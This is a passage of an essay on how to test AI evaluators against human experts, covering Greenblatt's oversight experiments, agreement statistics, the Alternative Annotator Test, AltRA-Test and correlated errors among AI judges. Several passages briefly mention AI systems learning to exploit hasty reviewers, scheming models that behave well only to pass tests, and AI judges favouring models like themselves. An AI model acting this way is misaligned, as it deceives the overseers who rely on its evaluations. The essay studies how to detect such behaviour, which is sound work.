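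The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical post, it was a different method, with a PGR of 78% on the chat task. So the trial doesn't show that the 97% method would fail at that scale. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they set up the 78% method poorly.

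Anthropic hopes that methods which work across many fields could eventually train AI systems to evaluate fuzzier research. That would require a final test on answers nobody had used during development, in addition to a high score on the tasks where the agents developed the methods.

### Predicting how experiments will turn out

Completed research can test judgment more directly, since an evaluator can predict the outcome before seeing it. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and several universities, tests whether language models can predict which changes to an AI system will help. The researchers collected more than 2,600 records of experiments from nine research settings. Together, the experiments had used over 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

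Giving the models lessons from earlier experiments made them better at ranking new ones in the same setting. The rank correlation between predictions and results, which runs from −1 to 1, rose by 0.27. The researchers then let the models choose which experiments to run, up to a fixed number. Lessons from the same setting increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, and lessons from other settings increased it by 11.6%, nearly three quarters as much.

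This study is useful evidence that some research judgment transfers, and it comes close to the test that would have shown whether Claude could tell good safety methods from bad ones before trying them. The evidence would be stronger if all the experiments had finished after the models' training data ended. But each experiment produced a number that determined which change was better, so the study didn't test how well a model interprets results, which is where the two rejected papers went wrong.

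### Greenblatt's behavioural tests

Greenblatt, in his essay for Redwood Research, wants to know how an AI's performance depends on the supervision it received. Developers would vary the quality of oversight during training, the length of the supervised tasks and how hard those tasks were to check. They would then test the resulting AIs on longer and harder tasks, using better oversight than in training. Ideally, they could graph the results and predict behaviour on tasks they cannot check, though he doubts that the measurements will be so clean.

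Suppose developers train one AI with feedback from reviewers who spend ten minutes on each case, and another with feedback from reviewers who spend a day. Experts then examine both AIs' work for a month. If the AI with ten-minute reviewers does much worse, it probably learnt to exploit hasty review, and the other AI may have learnt to exploit the mistakes that reviewers still make when they have a day. If the two do equally well, the quality of oversight may matter less. Greenblatt would look for training methods whose results hardly depend on the quality of oversight.

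He seems less worried about length than difficulty. If AIs will work alone for several months at 50 times human speed, developers could first run a trial a fifth as long, in which the AIs would complete a project worth several years of human work. The results would then have to hold for a period only five times as long as the trial. But people might need years to check such a project, because in some fields checking work takes about as much effort as doing it.

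Greenblatt therefore also suggests testing AIs on analogous problems from fields people understand better. Researchers could remove most of what is known about string theory from an AI's training data, then see whether the AI makes sensible progress from an early, confused stage. Today's physicists could judge the result much better than anyone can judge new work on alignment. He expects such analogies to allow the most thorough testing, but they would take a lot of effort to build. They are also less suited to strategic decisions, for which history offers fewer good tests.

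Unpublished conceptual research is another source of hidden answers. Greenblatt mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which hold unpublished work on some of the hardest questions to check. Testers could ask an AI the same questions and see whether it reproduces or improves on the findings, which it couldn't have read. But the findings come from a few researchers and may be wrong, so an AI that disagrees with them has not necessarily failed.

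Greenblatt expects these tests to be good enough to guide improvements but doesn't think they will provide high assurance. The tests have to support conclusions about work that people can't check and, in some cases, can't risk trying even once, such as building a smarter AI. Developers who keep adjusting their AI until it passes may also end up with one that does well only on those tests. He would use several unrelated kinds of test and check whether improvement on one carries over to the others. He thinks the whole effort would probably be a mess if only a few months were available.

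He also assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, since a scheming AI could behave well just to pass.

### From hidden answers to missing ones

All of these designs use questions whose answers somebody could eventually get, because otherwise nobody could score the test. Applying the results to cases where no answer is obtainable is still an extrapolation however many tests are run, though more tests can make it more reasonable.

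The most reassuring pattern would be an error rate that stays flat as cases become harder to check. Suppose developers train an evaluator only on cases that experts can settle in an hour, then test it on cases that take experts a week and others that take six months. Error rates of 1%, 1.1% and 1% across the three groups would give an organisation some reason to expect a similar rate on cases that experts can't settle at all. Rates of 1%, 2% and 4% would suggest a higher rate on those cases. The organisation in the earlier example could accept at most 3.5% on uncheckable cases, and the evaluator would already exceed that limit on the six-month cases, which people can still check.

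The most informative cases take the most work to settle. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake. If each takes an expert six months, that is 150 years of work, so the curve will usually be least precise at the end closest to the uncheckable cases. Testers also need to be careful about what they mean by "harder". A case that takes people six months because they have to run an experiment may be easy for an AI that has read about similar experiments. Other cases would stay uncheckable however long people spent on them, because nobody agrees what would count as an answer.

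Flat error rates would be much more convincing if they appeared in unrelated fields, and the number of fields matters more than the number of cases. If a method transfers in ten out of ten fields, the chance that it fails in another could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the new field is like a random draw from the same pool, but people chose the ten because they could obtain the answers.

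An evaluator would undermine the case for transfer if it repeated its supervisors' mistakes or stayed confident while its accuracy fell. So would a method that works in one field but does harm in the next, as the agents' second-best method did on code. A failure in a field close to the intended use should count for more than several successes in distant ones. To test judgments about scheming, for example, researchers could train some models to pursue a hidden aim and others not to, then ask an evaluator to tell them apart using the kind of evidence a safety team would have. An evaluator that failed this test would be a poor candidate for judging a new model. Passing would show that it can recognise aims people put there deliberately, but an aim that arose by accident in training might look quite different.

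## When does agreement with human experts justify replacing one?

For many judgments, the only answers available are the verdicts of human experts. A bar-exam board might compare its AI grader with its examiners and find that the AI agrees with an examiner on 80% of essays. The board can interpret that figure only if it knows how often two examiners agree with each other. If they agree on 95% of essays, the AI disagrees with examiners much more often than they disagree with each other. If they agree on 70%, the AI may be as good a grader as any of them.

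*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports tests of six language models on ten kinds of judgment, in which a model could qualify to replace a human with lower agreement than a model that failed on another task. In one task, crowd workers chose the relationship between two words, such as "shark" and "sharp", from 16 options. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority's choice only 39% of the time but passed the paper's test for replacing a worker. Two workers agreed with each other only 33% of the time. In another task, experts judged how well written responses supported queer young people who had asked for help. Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the experts' majority 54% of the time and failed, since two experts agreed with each other 69% of the time.

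### Agreement beyond chance

Judges can also agree by luck, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two examiners each pass or fail the same 100 essays:

| | Examiner B passes | Examiner B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Examiner A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 essays. But each of them passes 90% of candidates. If they handed out verdicts at random at that rate, both would pass 81% of the essays and both would fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

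kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two examiners each pass 90 of 100 essays and agree on 90, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each examiner passed half of the essays and they still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. In the first case, an AI grader that passed every essay would agree with examiner A on 90 essays, as often as examiner B does, but its kappa would be zero.

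Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger panels and to essays that some examiners didn't grade. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It can also count a B versus a C as a smaller disagreement than an A versus an F. For the two examiners, it is again about 0.44.

Neither measure has a natural pass mark. To decide whether an AI could replace an examiner, the board has to compare the AI with an examiner on the same essays and allow for chance differences in the sample.

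### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed their test for this comparison. An annotator is anyone who labels or scores items. The test can run with two annotators, but the researchers recommend at least three, because two people can't show what a wider group agrees on. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the AI, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out. (For numerical scores, use the typical distance from the remaining annotators' scores instead.)
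2. Let ρ_AI be the fraction of items on which the AI matches the others at least as well as the person does, and ρ_H the fraction on which the person matches them at least as well as the AI does. Ties count towards both.
3. Choose a margin ε that reflects how much cheaper and faster the AI is. The AI beats this person if the data rule out, at the chosen level of significance, that ρ_AI ≤ ρ_H − ε.
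4. Do the same for every other annotator, and make the threshold for significance stricter because several tests give luck several chances.
5. Divide the number of annotators the AI beats by the total. The AI passes if the result, the winning rate ω, is at least 0.5.

For the third step, the researchers calculate

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n),

where d is ρ_H − ρ_AI, n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. The more negative t is, the stronger the evidence for the AI.

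Suppose three examiners and an AI grade 100 essays. The AI's grade is closer than the first examiner's to the other two examiners' grades on 21 essays, the first examiner's is closer on 23, and they tie on 56. Ties count for both, so ρ_AI is 0.77, ρ_H is 0.79, and the difference d is 0.02. With a margin of 0.2, t is about −2.7 and the p-value is about 0.004, so the AI counts as beating this examiner. With a margin of 0.1, t is about −1.2 and the p-value is about 0.12, so it doesn't.

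The correction in the fourth step, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, accounts for the comparisons sharing annotators. With three examiners, the AI has to beat at least two of them. This requires two p-values of at most about 0.018, or three of at most about 0.027, instead of the usual 0.05.

Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items. With fewer than 30, the t-test's assumptions may fail, and the researchers suggest a different test. They require far fewer items than the 300 error-free cases needed to rule out an error rate above 1%, because the claim is much weaker. The board learns only that the AI is about as close to the other examiners as one of their colleagues is, which could be true of a grader that is often wrong.

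### How much worse may the AI be?

This is a non-inferiority test, so the researchers assume the AI is worse by more than the margin unless they find enough evidence to reject that assumption. If they test too few items, they may keep the human expert even though the AI is good enough, which is a safer mistake than replacing the expert with an AI that isn't.

The weak point is the margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts, because experts cost more and tend to be more reliable. A margin of 0.2 is generous because, with enough essays, an AI could pass even if the examiner were closer to the other examiners on 30% of them and the AI on only 12%. That might be acceptable to a researcher labelling restaurant reviews but not to a candidate whose licence depends on the grade. The choice of margin also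 decides many results. When the researchers varied it for four models, nearly all the models passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3, and all failed on all but one dataset with margins below 0.05. Whoever runs the test should therefore fix the margin before seeing any results and base it on how much harm errors would do.

The basic version of the test doesn't correct for chance either. In one dataset, experts rated whether summaries were consistent with the original articles, and 89% of the majority ratings were 5 out of 5. An AI that always answered 5 would tie with people on most items and pass. Mistral's 7B model, which did best on this question, gave similarly lopsided ratings, but across the whole dataset its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to items with rare labels. Anyone testing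 an AI code reviewer or safety monitor would need it, since most of the cases those systems check are harmless.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because all six models date from 2024 or earlier. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Success also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested could replace a student annotator in judging colour, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

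### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test requires a record of who gave each label, and each person has to label a few dozen items. Many collections of human judgments don't meet these conditions, for instance because hundreds of people contributed a few labels each. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTRA-TEST* that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected didn't meet the requirements of earlier tests. Their alternative, AltRA-Test, only requires each item to have at least three human labels, whoever gave them.

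The researchers draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and pick three human labels for each. In a copy of this all-human panel, they replace one randomly chosen label per item with the AI's label. They then calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel (R_H) and the mixed panel (R_M). The AI's effect on agreement is R_M − R_H. They repeat this hundreds of times with fresh samples and labels to see how much the result depends on which items and labels were drawn.

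With panels of three, the margin is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − R_H).

The mixed panel is allowed to show up to 10% more disagreement than the human panel. For a panel of k people, the researchers multiply this margin by 3/k, because one label matters less in a bigger panel. The AI passes if R_M − R_H + ε is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

If human agreement is 0.9, the mixed panel's agreement is allowed to be at most 0.01 lower. If human agreement is 0.6, the limit is 0.04. Suppose human agreement is 0.6, and the AI lowers it by 0.01 on average but by more than 0.06 in one repetition in 20. The AI fails, even though its average effect is well within the 0.04 limit. With more items, the results would vary less between repetitions, and the same AI might pass.

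The 10% understates how much the AI may differ from people, because one of the three pairs in the mixed panel is two humans. The two pairs that include the AI may disagree about 15% more often than two humans do, provided the AI uses each label about as often as people do. If two examiners disagree on 20% of essays, the AI may disagree with an examiner on up to 23%.

Omar and colleagues chose the 10% using simulated annotators, for whom they knew the right answers. With 200 items and four possible labels, the test accepted 98% of simulated AIs that were more accurate than the humans and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate AIs. On two-label tasks, it accepted only 82% of them, even with 200 items. Many verdicts that organisations want to hand over, such as whether to merge a code change, have only two possible answers, so 100 items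 may be too few for them.

### Which AI judges passed?

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every kind of input, so the tests covered 201 model-dataset pairs. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 pairs (35.3%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair, they passed in 95 (47.3%).

The second figure probably overestimates how well the models would do on new items, because the researchers chose the best prompt on the same items they used for the test. The best single method, a majority vote over the answers to three prompts, passed in 83 pairs (41.3%). But 11 of the 18 models were small open ones, which lowered the totals. With its best prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets.

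The task mattered more than the model or the prompt. With step-by-step reasoning, every model tested could replace a person in guessing a restaurant review's star rating, but none could in rating how persuasive an argument was, how hateful a post was or how lonely a writer seemed. On loneliness, agreement among the humans was 0.90, and adding even the best AI judge lowered it to 0.61. An organisation therefore can't rely on a model's reputation or on its success at a task that sounds similar.

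Some of the passes mean little. On five of the 20 datasets, human agreement was below 0.2. In four of these, people chose which of two generated images, videos, web pages or voices they preferred. When people hardly agree, an AI that answers at random behaves much like them. In the simulations, a random AI never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, and reporting that agreement alongside the result.

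One dataset had established answers, so passing the test could be compared with accuracy. It contained small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, and people got 94% of them right on average. Nine combinations of a model and a prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works where people are usually right and tend to make different mistakes.

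### Matching the average isn't beating the experts

Reports on AI evaluators sometimes point out that the AI agrees with the expert consensus more often than the experts agree with each other. This can easily happen even when the AI is the worse judge.

Suppose code reviewers are each right about 80% of changes and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree on 68% of changes, when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%). The majority of three reviewers is right about 90% of the time, because the other two usually outvote one reviewer's mistake. An AI that is right 75% of the time will match this majority on about 70% of changes. It therefore agrees with the majority more often than two reviewers agree with each other, even though it is wrong on 25% of changes and each reviewer is wrong on only 20%.

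The comparison is unfair because the AI is compared with a more reliable reference than the humans are. A fourth reviewer, no better than the other three, would match their majority on about 74% of changes. Calderon and colleagues therefore leave one person out and compare both that person and the AI with the same remaining people.

An AI can agree with a standard that several experts wrote together more often than a single expert does without being the better judge. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model of a takeover, and was developed with help from 502 current and former bankers. Several bankers agreed on the rubric for each task, which usually has more than 100 pass-or-fail criteria, and an AI verifier applies it to the spreadsheets and slides that AI agents produce. Because the rubric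 averages out individual bankers' preferences, a banker who marks the same work from experience will depart from it more often than a verifier that follows it line by line, even if the verifier understands much less about banking. For a fair comparison, individual bankers should mark the same files with the same rubric, and researchers should compare the verifier's marks and each banker's marks with those of the remaining bankers.

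### When the experts are wrong together

Averaging experts' answers removes mistakes they make separately but keeps the ones they share. Suppose experts answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They all get the same 10 wrong, perhaps because they learnt the same mistaken theory. On the other 90, each expert is independently wrong 5% of the time.

If experts answer 100 questions, all make the same mistake on 10 of them, and each errs independently on 5% of the other 90, then two experts will agree with each other on about 91 questions. An AI evaluator that has learnt the shared mistakes and makes no others will agree with an expert on about 96. An evaluator that is always right will agree with an expert on only about 86, because it disagrees with every expert on the 10 shared errors.

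By this measure, the evaluator with 10 wrong answers looks better than a human expert and the perfect one looks worse. This difference could determine whether an evaluator replaces an expert. Two experts disagree on about 8.6% of the questions, so an evaluator could disagree with an expert on up to about 9.8% and still pass AltRA-Test, if yes and no are equally common. The perfect evaluator disagrees on 14.5% and would fail, given enough questions, while the one that copies the experts would pass. Both could pass the Alternative Annotator Test with its margin of 0.2 for experts, but the one that copies the experts would still rank higher. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when judges choose between labels, an evaluator that always gives the annotators' majority answer gets a perfect score on their measure for ranking AI judges, whether or not the majority is right.

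Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test of this kind can detect errors that the AI shares with people. When they simulated a shared bias, their test still rejected almost all of the less accurate AIs. But in that simulation, each annotator made mistakes independently, and those who got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer. The simulation didn't include the more dangerous case, in which every annotator gets a question wrong.

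Disagreements can help reveal errors that the experts share. When the perfect evaluator disagrees with an expert who slipped, the other experts usually side with the evaluator, but on the 10 shared errors, every expert opposes it. An organisation should therefore have someone closely review cases where the evaluator contradicts a unanimous panel, instead of simply counting them against it. The reviewer should not know which answer came from the AI, and should preferably have different training from the panel. This review still misses any mistakes that the evaluator shares with the whole panel.

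Errors that experts share matter less when the experts' considered verdict is itself the standard, as when a bar-exam board decides how much credit an argument earns. They matter most for questions such as whether a model is scheming, where all the experts may have missed the same fact. On such questions, an AI evaluator's high agreement with safety researchers would be weak evidence that it is right.

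### What does a pass license?

An AI that passes either test can replace one typical annotator on the kind of item tested. Passing doesn't justify replacing several annotators, an unusually skilled one, or any annotator on other kinds of items.

"Typical" refers to the people who took part. AltRA-Test replaces a randomly chosen label, so a pass doesn't show that the AI matches the best expert in the group. Calderon and colleagues warn that an organisation could make its AI look good by recruiting careless annotators. Readers therefore need to know who the annotators were and how well they agreed. If only one trusted expert is available, the researchers suggest testing whether the AI or less qualified people come closer to that expert's verdicts. This helps an organisation decide whether to give routine work to an AI or to junior staff, but it can't show that the AI could replace the expert.

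A typical annotator may also be a poor substitute for some of the others. In one dataset, 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, and four models passed when Omar and colleagues tested them against the whole group. Only one passed in all 13 groups when they repeated the test by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed narrowly among Latinx annotators, and with so many tests, some failures could be due to chance. But when a verdict is supposed to reflect what a community accepts, a pass for the whole pool doesn't show that the AI fits a minority within it.

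People often test an evaluator on one kind of judgment and then rely on it for another. On BankerToolBench, the best AI agent, running GPT-5.4, met a little over half of the rubric criteria, but bankers considered none of its work ready to send to a client. An AI verifier that could replace a banker in checking single criteria might still make errors on most files. If it marked each of 100 criteria correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, it would mark the whole list correctly for only about 5% of files. Even a correct total score can hide a serious fault. If a rubric is worth 500 points and a critical criterion is worth 10, work that fails only that criterion still scores 98%. Before handing over the decision about sending work to clients, a bank would have to test the verifier on that decision.

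Evidence that an AI can replace one examiner doesn't show that it can replace a panel. Suppose three examiners grade every essay by majority vote. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. Replacing one of them with an AI that is also right 80% of the time would leave the panel just as accurate, provided the AI's errors are independent of the other examiners'. Replacing all three with the AI alone would roughly double the share of wrong grades, to 20%.

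## How much is consensus worth, among experts or among AI evaluators?

Replacing a whole panel with an AI also ends the discussion between its members. How much this matters depends on why they make mistakes, because discussion can correct some mistakes but not others.

Suppose three examiners grade a bar-exam essay. One gives a low grade because she skipped a paragraph, and a colleague can correct her by pointing to the page. Another hasn't heard of a recent court ruling that supports the candidate, and a colleague can tell him about it. Or all three may have read everything and know the same law, but disagree about how much credit a right answer deserves when the candidate leaves out the statute behind it. Discussion will reveal that they read the grading standard differently, but no fact about the essay will settle the matter, so someone with authority over the exam has to choose. Finally,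 all three may share a bias, such as a weakness for fluent prose, and because they agree on the grade, they have no disagreement to discuss.

Voting already corrects many individual mistakes, so discussion should add most when one member knows something the others don't. But groups are bad at using such knowledge. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of groups that could find the best option only by pooling facts held by different members. These groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. They discussed facts everyone already knew far more than facts only some members knew.

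### A protocol for discussion

A panel can get more out of discussion if its members form their own opinions first:

1. Each judge writes down a verdict and the reasons for it without seeing anyone else's.
2. The judges read each other's reasons, preferably without names, so that nobody defers to the most senior person.
3. Each judge privately gives a second verdict and notes what changed.
4. If the judges still disagree, they record the dissent and what it is about, instead of bargaining their way to one answer.

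The first verdicts show how often independent experts agree, which is the right baseline for an AI evaluator. The second verdicts are usually a better reference. The judges should see the AI's verdict only after giving both, if at all, because the annotators who checked the Universal Verifier agreed with it much more once they saw its answers. The recorded dissents show where an evaluator could disagree with the majority without being wrong.

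The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, works in a similar way. Panellists answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with reasons, and answer again. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi panels beat the simple average of answers from people who never interacted in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary group discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Structured exchange therefore usually helps, though a tally of studies doesn't show by how much.

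Seeing other people's answers without their reasons can be harmful. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students to estimate facts about subjects such as geography and crime, and let some of them see the others' estimates between rounds. Those students' answers moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group's estimate didn't get more accurate.

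Medical adjudication gives a better idea of which mistakes discussion removes. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retinal specialists grade photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists detected only 84% of the moderate or worse cases. The researchers examined 193 discrepancies between the two. In 36%, the majority had missed tiny bulges in blood vessels, and in another 20%, the cause was an artefact in the image. Most of these look like slips. But the specialists had more relevant training than the ophthalmologists, so discussion doesn't explain the whole difference, and any mistake the specialists agreed on became part of the standard.

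When experts read the standard differently, they can discuss and rewrite it. For *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), Namazov, Koref and Habernal needed guidelines for judging whether passages from a human rights case support the finding that a state violated someone's rights. Four legal experts independently labelled three decisions, met to resolve their disagreements and revised the guidelines, then repeated this with new decisions until they had covered twelve. Another group might have settled on different guidelines, so agreement after such a process partly reflects a choice the experts made together.

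### The Thai bar exam

Without such a process, a panel can disagree seriously without anyone noticing. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Five candidates had each answered three questions on partnership and company law. Every grader received the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer, and none saw another's grades.

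Under the regulation, a grade depends on both the conclusion and the reasoning. A right conclusion earns 0 to 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed with one another as closely as three leading models agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 for each group.

The examiners split over three answers to the remaining question, about a company director's authority to make deals with outsiders. The candidates reached the right conclusion but didn't name section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decides the case. The regulation has no rule for this omission. Examiner A considered the reasoning unusable without the citation, while B and C gave substantial credit for the rest of the argument.

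| Grader | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three leading models mentioned the missing section in every one of their explanations but gave it less weight than A did. Of all 26 models, 22 gave these answers an average of at least 5, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A's average, and it did so on just two of the three answers. Across all 15 answers, its grades hardly tracked A's.

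Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that AI judges converge on the majority reading where the regulation doesn't settle the question and agree universally elsewhere, but their figures only partly support this. On the first contested answer, the three leading models called the reasoning "acceptable", a middle position that no examiner took. On the 12 uncontested answers, the models' average grades ranged from 4.7 to 7.4, compared with 5.5 to 6.3 for the examiners. The main difference is still real, since one examiner in three would have failed the contested answers and almost none of the models would have.

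If the exam board replaced its examiners with the three leading models, alpha over all 15 answers would rise from 0.36 to 0.77. The board might well see this as an improvement, but it would lose the examiners' disagreement, which is the clearest sign that its regulation has a gap. That gap makes a difference of up to seven points out of ten for the first candidate.

Choosing an evaluator by its agreement with the panel makes this outcome more likely. The examiners' average for the first answer is 5.3. An evaluator that gives it 7.5, as B and C might, is off by 2.2 points, while one that gives it 1 is off by 4.3. So evaluators that read the regulation as A does tend not to be chosen, even if they grade everything else perfectly. An evaluator that gives 5.3 does best, even though no examiner thinks the answer deserves that mark. But selection can't explain why nearly all 26 models leaned the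 same way, because the researchers had picked them to cover different developers and sizes. It would only strengthen a tendency the models already had.

The study is small. The three contested answers all respond to one question, and the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. With only three examiners, A's reading may not be a minority view. If one of three randomly chosen examiners holds it, the share of all examiners who do could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The researchers also deliberately kept the examiners from comparing notes on sample answers beforehand. A short meeting would probably have exposed the disagreement. The board could then have decided how much to deduct for a missing citation and written that into the regulation for both examiners and models to follow.

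### The inpatient-diagnosis jury

Human panels sometimes agree with each other so poorly that an AI evaluator looks better by comparison. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) covers 300 cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. For each case, two specialists reviewed the records separately and then met to agree on a diagnosis. They looked at the hospital's own diagnosis only after they had agreed, and then scored one AI system's diagnosis from 1 to 5. The study needed more than 10,000 evaluations, too many for specialists, so the researchers used a jury of three AI models and compared its scores with the panels'. A second human panel also rescored 30 of the AI diagnoses.

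The jury's scores for diagnostic accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the first panels' scores, compared with 0.40 for the second panel. The jury also had the higher correlation on the other three qualities scored, including patient safety. But weighted kappa, which depends on the scores themselves as well as their order, was almost the same: 0.44 for the jury and 0.41 for the second panel. The jury ranked the diagnoses well but was about a point stricter than the first panels.

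The comparison is weaker than it looks. With only 30 cases, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.67. The second panel also didn't have the patients' records, so it could see the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning but couldn't check them. The jury had no records either. The test therefore shows that the jury can judge how closely one diagnosis matches another, but not that it can tell whether the first panel was right.

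The first panels may sometimes have been wrong. The researchers picked the 20 cases in which the panels and the AI systems disagreed most, and asked their most senior specialists to diagnose them after seeing both sides' answers. The AI jury then scored the panels and the AI systems against the senior diagnoses. The first panels averaged 2.57 out of 5, and nine of the ten AI systems scored higher, though only two of them clearly. This suggests that two specialists can study a case separately, discuss it and still agree on the wrong diagnosis, in which case their consensus would count against an evaluator that was right. The result doesn't show that AI systems generally diagnose better than specialists, because strong disagreement is most likely where somebody has made a mistake, and three of the systems being scored were also on the jury.

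### AI judges that make the same mistakes

The ten AI systems in the hospital study tended to do badly on the same cases, and the correlation between two systems' scores was typically about 0.59. Some of this is due to hard cases and to mistakes by the panels, but other research also finds that AI systems share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different developers. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random from three wrong options.

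Counting how often two models agree isn't a good measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate, much as Cohen's kappa subtracts chance agreement. Suppose two judges each decide 80% of yes-or-no cases correctly. With independent errors, they would agree on 68% of cases. If they actually agree on 87%, the measure is (0.87 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.6. When one of these judges is wrong, the other is wrong too about two thirds of the time, instead of a fifth. (The full measure also takes into account the probability that each model gives to every option.)

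By this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models, and the judges favoured models similar to themselves. The average correlation between judges' scores and similarity was 0.84. This was partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The study tested older models, but the bias extended beyond each judge's own family, so buying an evaluator from a different developer isn't enough to make it independent.

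*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether judges with a different design make different mistakes. It compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three recent language models on the same 5,003 judgments from benchmarks with human labels. The decision models read a rubric and return a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any reasoning. The researchers then took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded criteria, 84 errors in all, and checked how the language models had judged the same cases.

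The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%) and the Decider's in 218 (86.5%). If the errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about half. That baseline already allows for a shared tendency to be strict, because it counts how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other work with the same criterion and correct grade. No jury that combined the judges' verdicts was significantly more accurate than its best member.

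Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels. Where several people had rated the work, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items that divided the raters. On those items the AI judges may have taken the other side, as most of the models did against examiner A. In one exception, when the Decider graded learners' essays, the language models repeated its confident errors no more often than chance would predict. They were still wrong about all of those essays, often by giving even lower grades.

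### Five judges that count as one and a half

A standard formula shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. Suppose k judges are equally accurate, each judge's score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The error in their average score then has variance

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The average of n independent judges has an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

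n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.6, five judges count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges, and ten count as about 1.6. No matter how many the organisation adds, the total never exceeds 1/r, which is about 1.7. One AI judge and one equally accurate human whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 also count as about 1.7, so adding that person to a single AI judge helps as much as adding an unlimited number of similar AI judges.

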